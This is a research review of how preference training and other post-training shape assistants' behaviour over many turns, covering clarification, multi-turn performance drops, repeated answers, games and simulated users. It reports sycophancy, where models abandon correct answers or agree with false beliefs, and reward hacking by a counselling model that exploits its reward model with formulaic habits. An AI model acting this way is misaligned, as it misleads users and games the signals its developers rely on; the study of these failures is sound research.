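Many users want an answer straight away, and a low rate of questions is sometimes right. Suppose answering a question takes ten seconds and correcting an unsuitable menu takes a minute. If 30% of users would need to correct the menu, they lose an average of 18 seconds when the model skips the question, so it is worth asking. If only 10% would, the average user loses just 6 seconds, so asking wastes time. Herlihy and colleagues also weigh usefulness against effort, and they distinguish asking up to three questions from what they call interrogation. Their prompt to encourage clarification helped simulated users whose requests were vague, but the benefit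 disappeared as the requests became more complete.

Guessing what a user wants can also work better than asking poor questions. Bose and colleagues tested a method that asked no questions and assumed every user had average preferences. It scored 72 to 82, higher than asking the reinforcement-learning model's five questions on three of the four kinds of problem. They also cite a benchmark in which 29% of frontier models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to an answer that suited that user less well than a generic one.

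People may be more patient with questions than the objection assumes. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before they saw the assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it immediately. Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. However, their recommendations also took account of their answers, which may explain part of the difference. Paid participants also have less reason to resent a delay than someone in a hurry.

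Two of each participant's three recommendations broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to fit the lock themselves, respect their answer, and still recommend an option that missed the one-week deadline for fitting it. People who had answered questions spent less time checking and accepted more of the faulty recommendations unchanged, especially when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. A reward model trained on their satisfaction ratings would have favoured asking questions without accounting for these extra mistakes.

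## Whether preference training explains failures over many turns

The answer to a clarifying question helps only if the assistant uses it. Someone planning the anniversary dinner might mention their vegetarian mother in the first message, the number of guests in the third and the budget in the fifth, and the assistant has to plan one menu that fits all three. Models are much worse at this than when they get the same facts in a single message. Preference training is a plausible cause because it usually rewards one reply at a time, but so does much of the training that doesn't use preferences.

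### The same task, whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary test questions across several turns. One question asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one fact per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours, and must then change its answer to five.

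Researchers tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds: code, database queries, software commands, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. Models scored 39% lower on average when a task came in pieces over several turns than when it came all at once. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a task into two pieces was enough to hurt performance.

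On the tasks marked right or wrong, the test is lenient because a model can make several attempts, with the conversation continuing until it gets the answer or the user runs out of facts. But the test is also harder than most real conversations, because few people reveal their needs one fact at a time. Laban and colleagues also left out creative tasks, so the 39% figure may not apply to planning a dinner.

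They attribute most of the drop to lost reliability rather than lost ability. They ran each task ten times in each format and defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the tasks lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. These measures are blunt for pass-or-fail tasks. If a model drops from ten correct runs to five, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. The figures show that models can often still solve the split tasks, but they don't show why the models fail so often.

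Early guesses seem to be part of the reason models fail over many turns. On code and mathematics, models averaged 64.4 when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation, and 30.9 when they did so in the first fifth. Some of this gap may arise because a correct answer ends the conversation. If Laban and colleagues counted only the turns that took place, successful first attempts would tend to fall in the last fifth. But working programs from the split tasks were also 27% longer than those from the whole tasks, which suggests that models patch their old drafts instead of starting again.

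Restating the facts at the end helped only partly. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the facts were spread over the conversation and 76.6 when the user also repeated all of them in a final message. It scored 90.9 when that list was the only message, so something in the earlier conversation still lowered its score even after it had every fact.

### How newer models do

Newer models still do worse over many turns. Some lose less than older models, but at least one lost more. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the six kinds of task on five models and measured the loss on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, while the much older GPT-4o lost 0.193. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used four of the tasks and revealed the facts in a logical order.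 GPT-5.2 lost 43 points out of 100, while the older GPT-4o-mini lost 33.

Scores also fall in other kinds of conversation, but it's harder to say why. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 75.2 on real patients' first medical questions and 59.0 on their next ones. *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones. *ToolTurns* also warns that its judge doesn't have access to the tool results from earlier requests and may mark down replies that reuse them.

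### Whether early guessing is a mistake

Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models guess early because guessing pays. Training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, so a model with half a request does well to work out what a typical user would want and answer that. On this account, the model is able to do the task but has the wrong task in mind. They split its performance into two parts:

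$$P(\text{reply}\mid\text{conversation}) = \sum_{\text{intent}} P(\text{reply}\mid\text{intent})\;P(\text{intent}\mid\text{conversation}).$$

If a model understands 60% of tasks, and solves 90% of those and none of the rest, it will solve 54% overall. Better reasoning raises only the share of understood tasks that the model solves.

Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. For each kind of task, a language model compares five failed conversations with the same requests stated in full and writes rules for interpreting the user. One rule is to treat a user who hasn't approved the last answer as dissatisfied with it. The mediator follows these rules to rewrite the conversation as a single complete request, and the assistant sees only that request.

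| Model | Whole task | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on whole tasks, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Rewriting recovered more than half of the loss for each model. A tool that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5, and a summary raised it to 54.7, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem.

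Liu, Zhu and colleagues also claim that larger models and better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. That information is missing after the first message, but the simulated user has normally revealed all of it by the last one. The mediator relies on it to recover the full request.

Training can also close much of the gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, first used SFT to teach models to wait or ask for missing facts, but the models then waited too often. Next, they gave the original model all the facts in one message and trained the version that received them in pieces to match the original model's word probabilities for the final answer. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters regained 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost on mathematics. The models were trained and tested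 with the same kind of simulated user, so the gains may be smaller with real people. Still, the models evidently already had the ability, and the training recovered it without using human preferences.

Training a model to imitate a stronger assistant works less well, perhaps because stronger assistants have the same problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps about 60% of its score when a task is given in pieces over several turns. Two Qwen models trained to imitate it kept 63% and 55%. The paper instead proposes rewarding models for correct answers and for not answering when they can't yet do so.

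### What a similar drop across models can show

Liu, Zhu and colleagues note that the relative loss in Laban and colleagues' data is much the same for weak and strong models. They put the loss at about 60%, but that is roughly the share of the score that models kept, not the share they lost. They think pretraining and alignment have given all these models the same picture of an average user.

That may be right, but a similar drop across models doesn't show that preference training caused it. The models also learned from similar text and from example replies, and they all took the same artificial test. DeepSeek R1, whose training relied heavily on checkable rewards, kept 61% of its score, and Llama 3.3 kept 64%. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to run the split tasks on one model before and after it.

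The nearest thing to such a comparison suggests that SFT can do as much harm as ordinary DPO. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) further trained the finished Llama 3.1 assistant on which instructions to obey when they conflict, then scored it on 80 two-turn conversations. Before this training, the model's score fell by 1.04 points from the first turn to the second. It fell by 1.45 after SFT and by 1.48 after ordinary DPO. Two modified forms of DPO produced larger drops of 1.75 and 1.78, and the paper suggests that DPO teaches a model to commit to its first answer. The ordinary DPO result gives that idea little support, since the drop was almost the same after SFT. The training data were also unusual, and the starting model had already had preference training.

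### How a model's own replies affect later ones

Everything an assistant writes becomes part of the text it reads on the next turn. Laban and colleagues suspected that models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,973 finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again.

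Blanking the five models' earlier replies raised their average score from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the 0.186 they had lost on average when tasks came in pieces. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 for software commands but fell by 0.133 for code, where keeping an earlier draft may help. Among tasks marked right or wrong, blanking fixed 51% of failures but turned 15% of successes into failures. Padding the blanked replies to their original length made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't come from shortening the conversation.

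The mediator also hides the assistant's earlier replies, which may explain some of its 41-point gain for GPT-5.2 on software commands. But it also gained 30 points on code, where hiding the replies usually lowers scores, so the rewriting itself must account for much of the improvement.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done much worse than when given the whole task at once. At least one replacement helped in 64% of the conversations. That figure overstates the benefit, because each conversation got about six tries and the model's new replies can differ by chance, even at temperature 0. On average, a replacement helped at 32% of positions, hurt at 11% and made no difference at the rest. In a stricter check with one Qwen model, they compared edited conversations with new runs of the unedited ones, and editing still raised the average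 score by 0.085.

The experiment shows that a model's own earlier text can cause it to make mistakes later. It doesn't show which stage of training makes the model vulnerable to this, and a base model also continues from whatever text it has already written.

### Repeating an answer that failed

A user who says "try again" tells the assistant only that its last answer was wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, allowing one attempt per problem and rewarding correct answers. They then gave it five turns per problem and asked it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed all five times, it gave the same answer every time.

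Models trained by other teams showed the same tendency. The share of different answers over several turns fell after reinforcement learning in every comparison, from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The explanation that Liu, Wang and colleagues give connects narrowing with inflexibility. If $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $H$ is the entropy of the answers, the chance that two independent attempts match is

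$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \ge e^{-H}.$$

At an entropy of 0.2, two attempts will match at least 82% of the time, but only if the model answers each time as though the conversation had just begun. A model that takes "try again" into account can avoid its last answer, even if it chose that answer from a narrow range. Narrowing therefore leads to repetition when the model also ignores the feedback.

These rewards came from checking answers, not from preferences, so the study is evidence against training on single turns in general. It also doesn't show that the training made models worse overall. Although the small Qwen model became worse at looking for another answer when it was wrong, the share of problems it solved within five attempts rose from 52% before training to 80% after it.

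Their remedy keeps the checkable reward but allows up to five attempts in training. A correct answer gets a smaller reward the later it comes, and repeated answers carry a penalty. This raised the success rate on the same kind of problem to 88.5%. But the model receives the message only after a wrong answer, so this training doesn't teach it to defend a correct one.

### Giving up an answer that was right

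Many assistants have the opposite problem. They apologise and change a correct answer when the user doubts it. Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy, and it can also happen in a single reply, such as when the question assumes something untrue.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes this more common. They start from the best solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. For a user with a false belief, sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Training then changes the odds of agreement by the factor

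$$\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda} \text{ over agreeing replies}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda} \text{ over correcting replies}}.$$

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher than every correction. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the trained model agrees 40% of the time, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it agrees 65% of the time. Training barely changes a model that almost never agreed to begin with; one that started at 0.1% would still agree less than 1% of the time at $\lambda = 0.05$.

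The reward gap between agreement and correction comes from raters' preferences. Its average depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, which can favor corrections even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, an average of about −0.09. The reward model therefore scores corrections higher on average, even though agreement usually wins. With a weak KL penalty, a few exceptionally high scores can matter more than the average.

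Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the best-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

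The same reward model can make an assistant more sycophantic about some things and less so about others. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favoured correcting the user on most questions, but in the one pair of models they compared, the RLHF version was still more sycophantic overall than the SFT version. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop sycophancy from rising, a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but they haven't trained a model with it.

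*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) finds that models already give in to a challenge that offers no argument after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so preference training isn't the only source of the problem. In the Tulu 3 line, the SFT version gives in most, and preference training with DPO makes it give in less. In the OLMo 2 line, models give in more after every stage. Pressure also works better once the model has answered. On questions whose answers they knew, the trained models gave in 61% to 100% of the time when the pressure came in a second message, compared with 12% to 52% when it came in the first.

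### Whether both failures are a loss of flexibility

The term "reduced flexibility" fits a model that still answers "three hours" after being told about the melting snowballs, but it poorly describes one that drops a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful. The second model changes its answer too easily, and it would score as very flexible on a test that counted changed answers.

Whether a model should change its answer depends on how strongly the user's message suggests that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is 90% sure, and users ask "Are you sure?" after 80% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the question should lower its confidence only to about 82%, so it should keep its answer. In the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a similar message, "try again", followed only wrong answers, so the model should always have dropped its last answer.

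Both failures come from giving the user's message the wrong weight, and the same training could cause both. A rater who sees one reply at a time may like both a confident guess and an apology that agrees with them. But critics who call the result inflexibility need to say what the model should have responded to. Otherwise, developers could try to fix it by making the model easier to talk out of correct answers.

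### Rewarding whole conversations

If judging single replies is the problem, judging longer stretches of conversation might solve it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained CollabLLM this way in simulated conversations. But in tests by Bose and colleagues, CollabLLM's explanations suited users no better than a prompted model's.

Longer training conversations don't make the reward more trustworthy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. They first trained it on single replies. During this training, they tested it on MindEval, a benchmark of multi-turn mental health conversations. The reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training.

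This is some of the most direct evidence that too much preference training can make conversations worse, because the model and the reward stayed the same and only the amount of training changed. The largest fall, from 3.29 to 2.52, was in a rating of whether replies sounded natural and avoided repeated or formulaic phrases. By the end, about 60% of replies to new conversations began with "Okay". The earlier rise means that some of this training improved the conversations. The main limitation is that Baldo and colleagues trained each model on only one kind of task, counselling or story writing, while commercial assistants learn from many kinds at once.

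They then tried training over several turns. The model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one given the conversation so far. They thought it might now give lower scores to a counsellor who began every reply with "Okay". But the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and some of the same habits came back, such as asking several questions at once.

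This doesn't settle whether rewarding whole conversations would work, because the reward was the average of the scores for the separate replies. A good question could now raise the reward by leading to better replies later, but the reward model never scored whether the conversation as a whole had helped the patient.

Adding penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of the counsellor's replies and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then took points off any reply that showed one. With penalties, single-reply training ended at an average of 3.84 on MindEval instead of 3.39, and the score also held up in multi-turn training. Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons in which the reply with a bad habit lost. The MindEval score still rose and then fell, and most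 of the habits that appeared were new.

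## Games and role simulation, where assistant habits are a handicap

People who ask for help usually benefit when the assistant is predictable and forthcoming, but an opponent in a game can exploit both habits. A buyer who always reveals the most they would pay will end up paying it, and someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to anyone who notices. Playing another person can also require being vague or stubborn, which developers have little reason to teach an assistant. If post-training makes models less flexible, the damage should be easiest to see in games and role simulation.

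### Why predictable players lose

Any fixed choice in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten, so the safe approach is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. A player who chooses each move with a probability of one third breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose instead that a model plays rock with probability $p$ and splits the rest equally between paper and scissors. An opponent who knows this will play paper every time, which beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the opponent's average gain per round is

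$$p-\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{3p-1}{2}.$$

At $p=0.5$, the opponent wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, for a net gain of 0.25 per round. At $p=0.9$, the opponent wins 90% and loses 5%, for a net gain of 0.85.

### One base model and four post-trained versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the Llama 3.1 base model against four post-trained versions. Three came from successive stages of the Tulu 3 recipe (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Llama-Instruct, Meta's own release. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with the previous rounds listed in the prompt. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely move.

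In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program looked in the most likely one. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter models. Net scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, net | Move guessed | Hide-and-seek, net | Hiding place guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 33.3% | 71.4 | 14.3% |
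| Base | −15.0 | 49.4% | 51.0 | 24.5% |
| SFT | −21.3 | 47.7% | 6.2 | 46.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | −34.0 | 55.2% | −30.2 | 65.1% |
| Full Tulu 3 recipe | −33.6 | 55.9% | −33.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | 67.1% | −38.0 | 69.0% |

The base model had the best net scores, but in rock-paper-scissors the program correctly guessed the SFT version's move slightly less often than the base model's. The base model scored better because it won more often when the program guessed wrong, while the SFT version tied more often. In hide-and-seek, SFT made the model much more predictable, and DPO increased its predictability by almost as much again.

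DPO lowered the net score in both games at both model sizes. Since each Tulu version builds on the previous one, the drop can be traced to the DPO stage.

All four post-trained versions were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models were about equally predictable after wins and losses, and slightly less predictable after ties. West and Potts compare the post-trained models' pattern to people's habit of growing more confident after a good result. These models did respond to the history of the game, but in a way that an opponent could exploit. However, they may have just been returning to their most likely move rather than reacting to the result, since winning or tying against this program meant that they had just played a different move.

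Raising the temperature doesn't easily fix the problem. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. At higher temperatures, the extra variety was mostly invalid answers. Telling the model to avoid its most common answer doesn't help much either. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for random numbers from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of replies.

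West and Potts also ran four small poetry contests. People judged a base-model poem the most original each time, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly with originality (−0.08), so training a model on preferences like these would do little to reward surprising writing.

### Ordinary opponents, reasoning and random-number tools

In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary opponents can't see a model's probabilities and have to infer its habits from its moves. Ten rounds may be too few for that unless the habit is strong. A model that favours rock still breaks even on average against someone who plays at random. Perfectly random play also only breaks even on average, so a player who wants to win has to find patterns in the opponent's moves.

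*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a program-discovery tool, to find programs that describe how people and models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It concluded that frontier models can be capable of deeper strategic behaviour than people. A model that loses to a program that reads its probabilities therefore wouldn't necessarily lose to a person.

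The models that West and Potts tested also chose their moves without reasoning first. Reasoning helps a model work out the right mix of moves, but *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models can find the correct strategy for the game matching pennies and then fail to carry it out.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found the same in six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version of Foster's game, a player earns $80 if both players choose the first option, $20 if both choose the second, and $10 if they differ. The first option is tempting, but the opponent gains equally from avoiding a match on either one. The player should therefore choose each option half the time, so that the opponent can't exploit a preference for either. In games with these payoff proportions, the reasoning models chose the tempting option 95% to 99.7% of the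 time, and 96% of the people in an earlier experiment chose it too. In all 28 replies that Foster read from two of the models, the model worked out the equilibrium and then argued for a single choice.

Favoring one option is not necessarily a mistake in a single game against a stranger. If the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy, both options have the same average payoff. The habit becomes a disadvantage when many people rely on the same model, because an opponent can learn it from one copy and exploit it against another.

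A random-number tool solved only part of the problem. When Foster told the models what probabilities to use, all six followed them closely with the tool. In the game, they had to decide whether to use it. Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly always did and GPT-6 Luna usually did, and Foster detected no gain for an opponent against either. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes for matching were equal, but in only 7% when one was larger. An opponent could earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff when playing Gemma 4 or any of the three remaining models.

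In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), Foster gave models system-generated random choices and found that prompts could guide stronger models to use them well, while weaker models tended to stay predictable. Foster didn't test base models, so the study can't show whether preference training causes this predictability. West and Potts point out that losing the ability to randomize might make models safer, since mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

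### Predicting people once a game has a history

Negotiators also need to anticipate the other side. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. Each model read the game so far and gave a probability for each choice the person could make, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. The base model's predictions correlated more closely with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons.

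The base models' advantage depended on the players having a history with each other. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model did better, by 82 to 4. Post-trained models also did better on games played only once, by 57 to 14. The researchers think that post-training shifts predictions towards what people ought to do, which works until players start to retaliate or build reputations.

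This result fits the complaint that assistants adapt poorly as an interaction develops. But it measures how well models predict people, not how well they play or converse, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

### Why assistants make compliant users

Developers often have one language model play the user while they test or train another, as Bose and colleagues did in their experiments on asking questions. A real person planning the anniversary dinner might ask for ideas and mention their vegetarian mother only after seeing lamb among the suggestions. An assistant playing that person is likely to give the guest list, the budget and everyone's diet in its first message.

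*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a travel-planning task. The simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The real person and the base model said they were fine. The instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

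Instruction-tuned simulators expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message across model families, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. These figures exaggerate the gap because the tuned models repeated the wording of their lists, which made their preferences easier for the labelling model to detect.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. On a realism scale from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions, so these models don't always ask too few questions.

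Realism scores can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four sets of tests all failed to detect a simulated user who gave one agent unfairly favourable feedback.

Habits that are useful in an assistant can make a model worse at simulating other roles. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user asking a question. When the other speaker said it didn't know and suggested a different topic, GPT-4o kept to its original question only 71% of the time. In another test, the other speaker asked GPT-4o to answer its own question. GPT-4o stayed in the user role 39% of the time and otherwise tried to help.

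A user should keep pursuing what they came for, while an assistant should usually follow when the conversation changes direction. GPT-4o was prompted to act as a user and didn't stay in role, which is a failure of steerability. But it wasn't trained for that role, and the same model won't necessarily have this problem when giving ordinary help.

### Base and assistant models as starting points

Naous and colleagues also trained models to play users, using 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model received a general description of what the user wanted and learned to write the user's messages. They gave the same training to the base and assistant versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

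| Measure | From the assistant | From the base model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 8.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 56.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role | 95.5% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeps to the original request | 97.8% | 94.7% | – |

Starting from the base model led to more humanlike writing, while starting from the assistant led to slightly better adherence to the role and request. Training had therefore removed most of the assistant's tendency to slip back into helping, but less of its writing style.

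The model trained from the base version, UserLM-8b, was also a harder user to help. A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on mathematics and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic conversations, but some of it may have come from the demands UserLM-8b often added to the original task. The researchers also stopped UserLM-8b from ending conversations and rejected any message longer than 25 words.

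Starting from a base model doesn't guarantee a realistic user, either. On the customer-service tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for realism, below the 69.5 of a slightly smaller Qwen assistant that was only prompted. Better prompts can also help. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) raised DeepSeek V3.1's score for realistic behaviour from 56.2 to 70.8 by giving it evolved personas, while people scored 88.0.

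Kang and colleagues offer an explanation for the base models' advantage in style. They describe a base model as a mixture of the many people who might be speaking. If $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the next message and $z$ a possible speaker, then in simplified form

$$P(u\mid c)=\sum_z P(u\mid c,z)\,P(z\mid c).$$

Each new message gives the model evidence about who is speaking, so $P(z\mid c)$ shifts towards people who would write that way. On this account, post-training leaves the model with one assistant voice, whose personality is largely independent of the conversation.

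Kang and colleagues' tests on seven pairs of models and five collections of dialogue mostly support this. Base models' messages were generally closer to people's and more varied, although Qwen2.5's assistant version matched the pattern of requests and answers in human dialogue slightly better than its base version. Base models sometimes wandered off topic or lost track of the speaker's aims, so the researchers had a base model write several candidate messages and an assistant choose one. This combination, called a tandem model, kept nearly all the base model's variety and gave the best overall results.

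### Using preference training to make users less compliant

Preference training can also make simulated users more realistic. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) wanted simulated users that would expose faults in a mental health chatbot. Assistants that were only prompted to play users were "unrealistically compliant", and the chatbot made fewer mistakes with them than with real users.

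Zhu and colleagues used SFT to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant on real users' messages. They then trained a detector to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and used DPO to favour messages the detector scored as more realistic. They repeated this process three times.

| Measure | After SFT | After three rounds of DPO | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct three-word sequences | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.965 |
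| Match with the chatbot's style | 0.699 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| Correlation with the chatbots' real failure rates | 0.53 | 0.78 | – |
| How often people picked out the real conversation | 67% | 55% | – |

A score of 50% in the last row would mean that people were guessing. DPO restored variety that SFT had removed. It also brought the simulator's adjustment to its partner's style back to the human level, though that change was small. DPO had the opposite effect here from the one critics expect because the reward penalized simulators that were easy to detect, and repeating itself or agreeing too readily made a simulator easier to detect. The company behind the chatbot led the study, and members of its own team judged the conversations.
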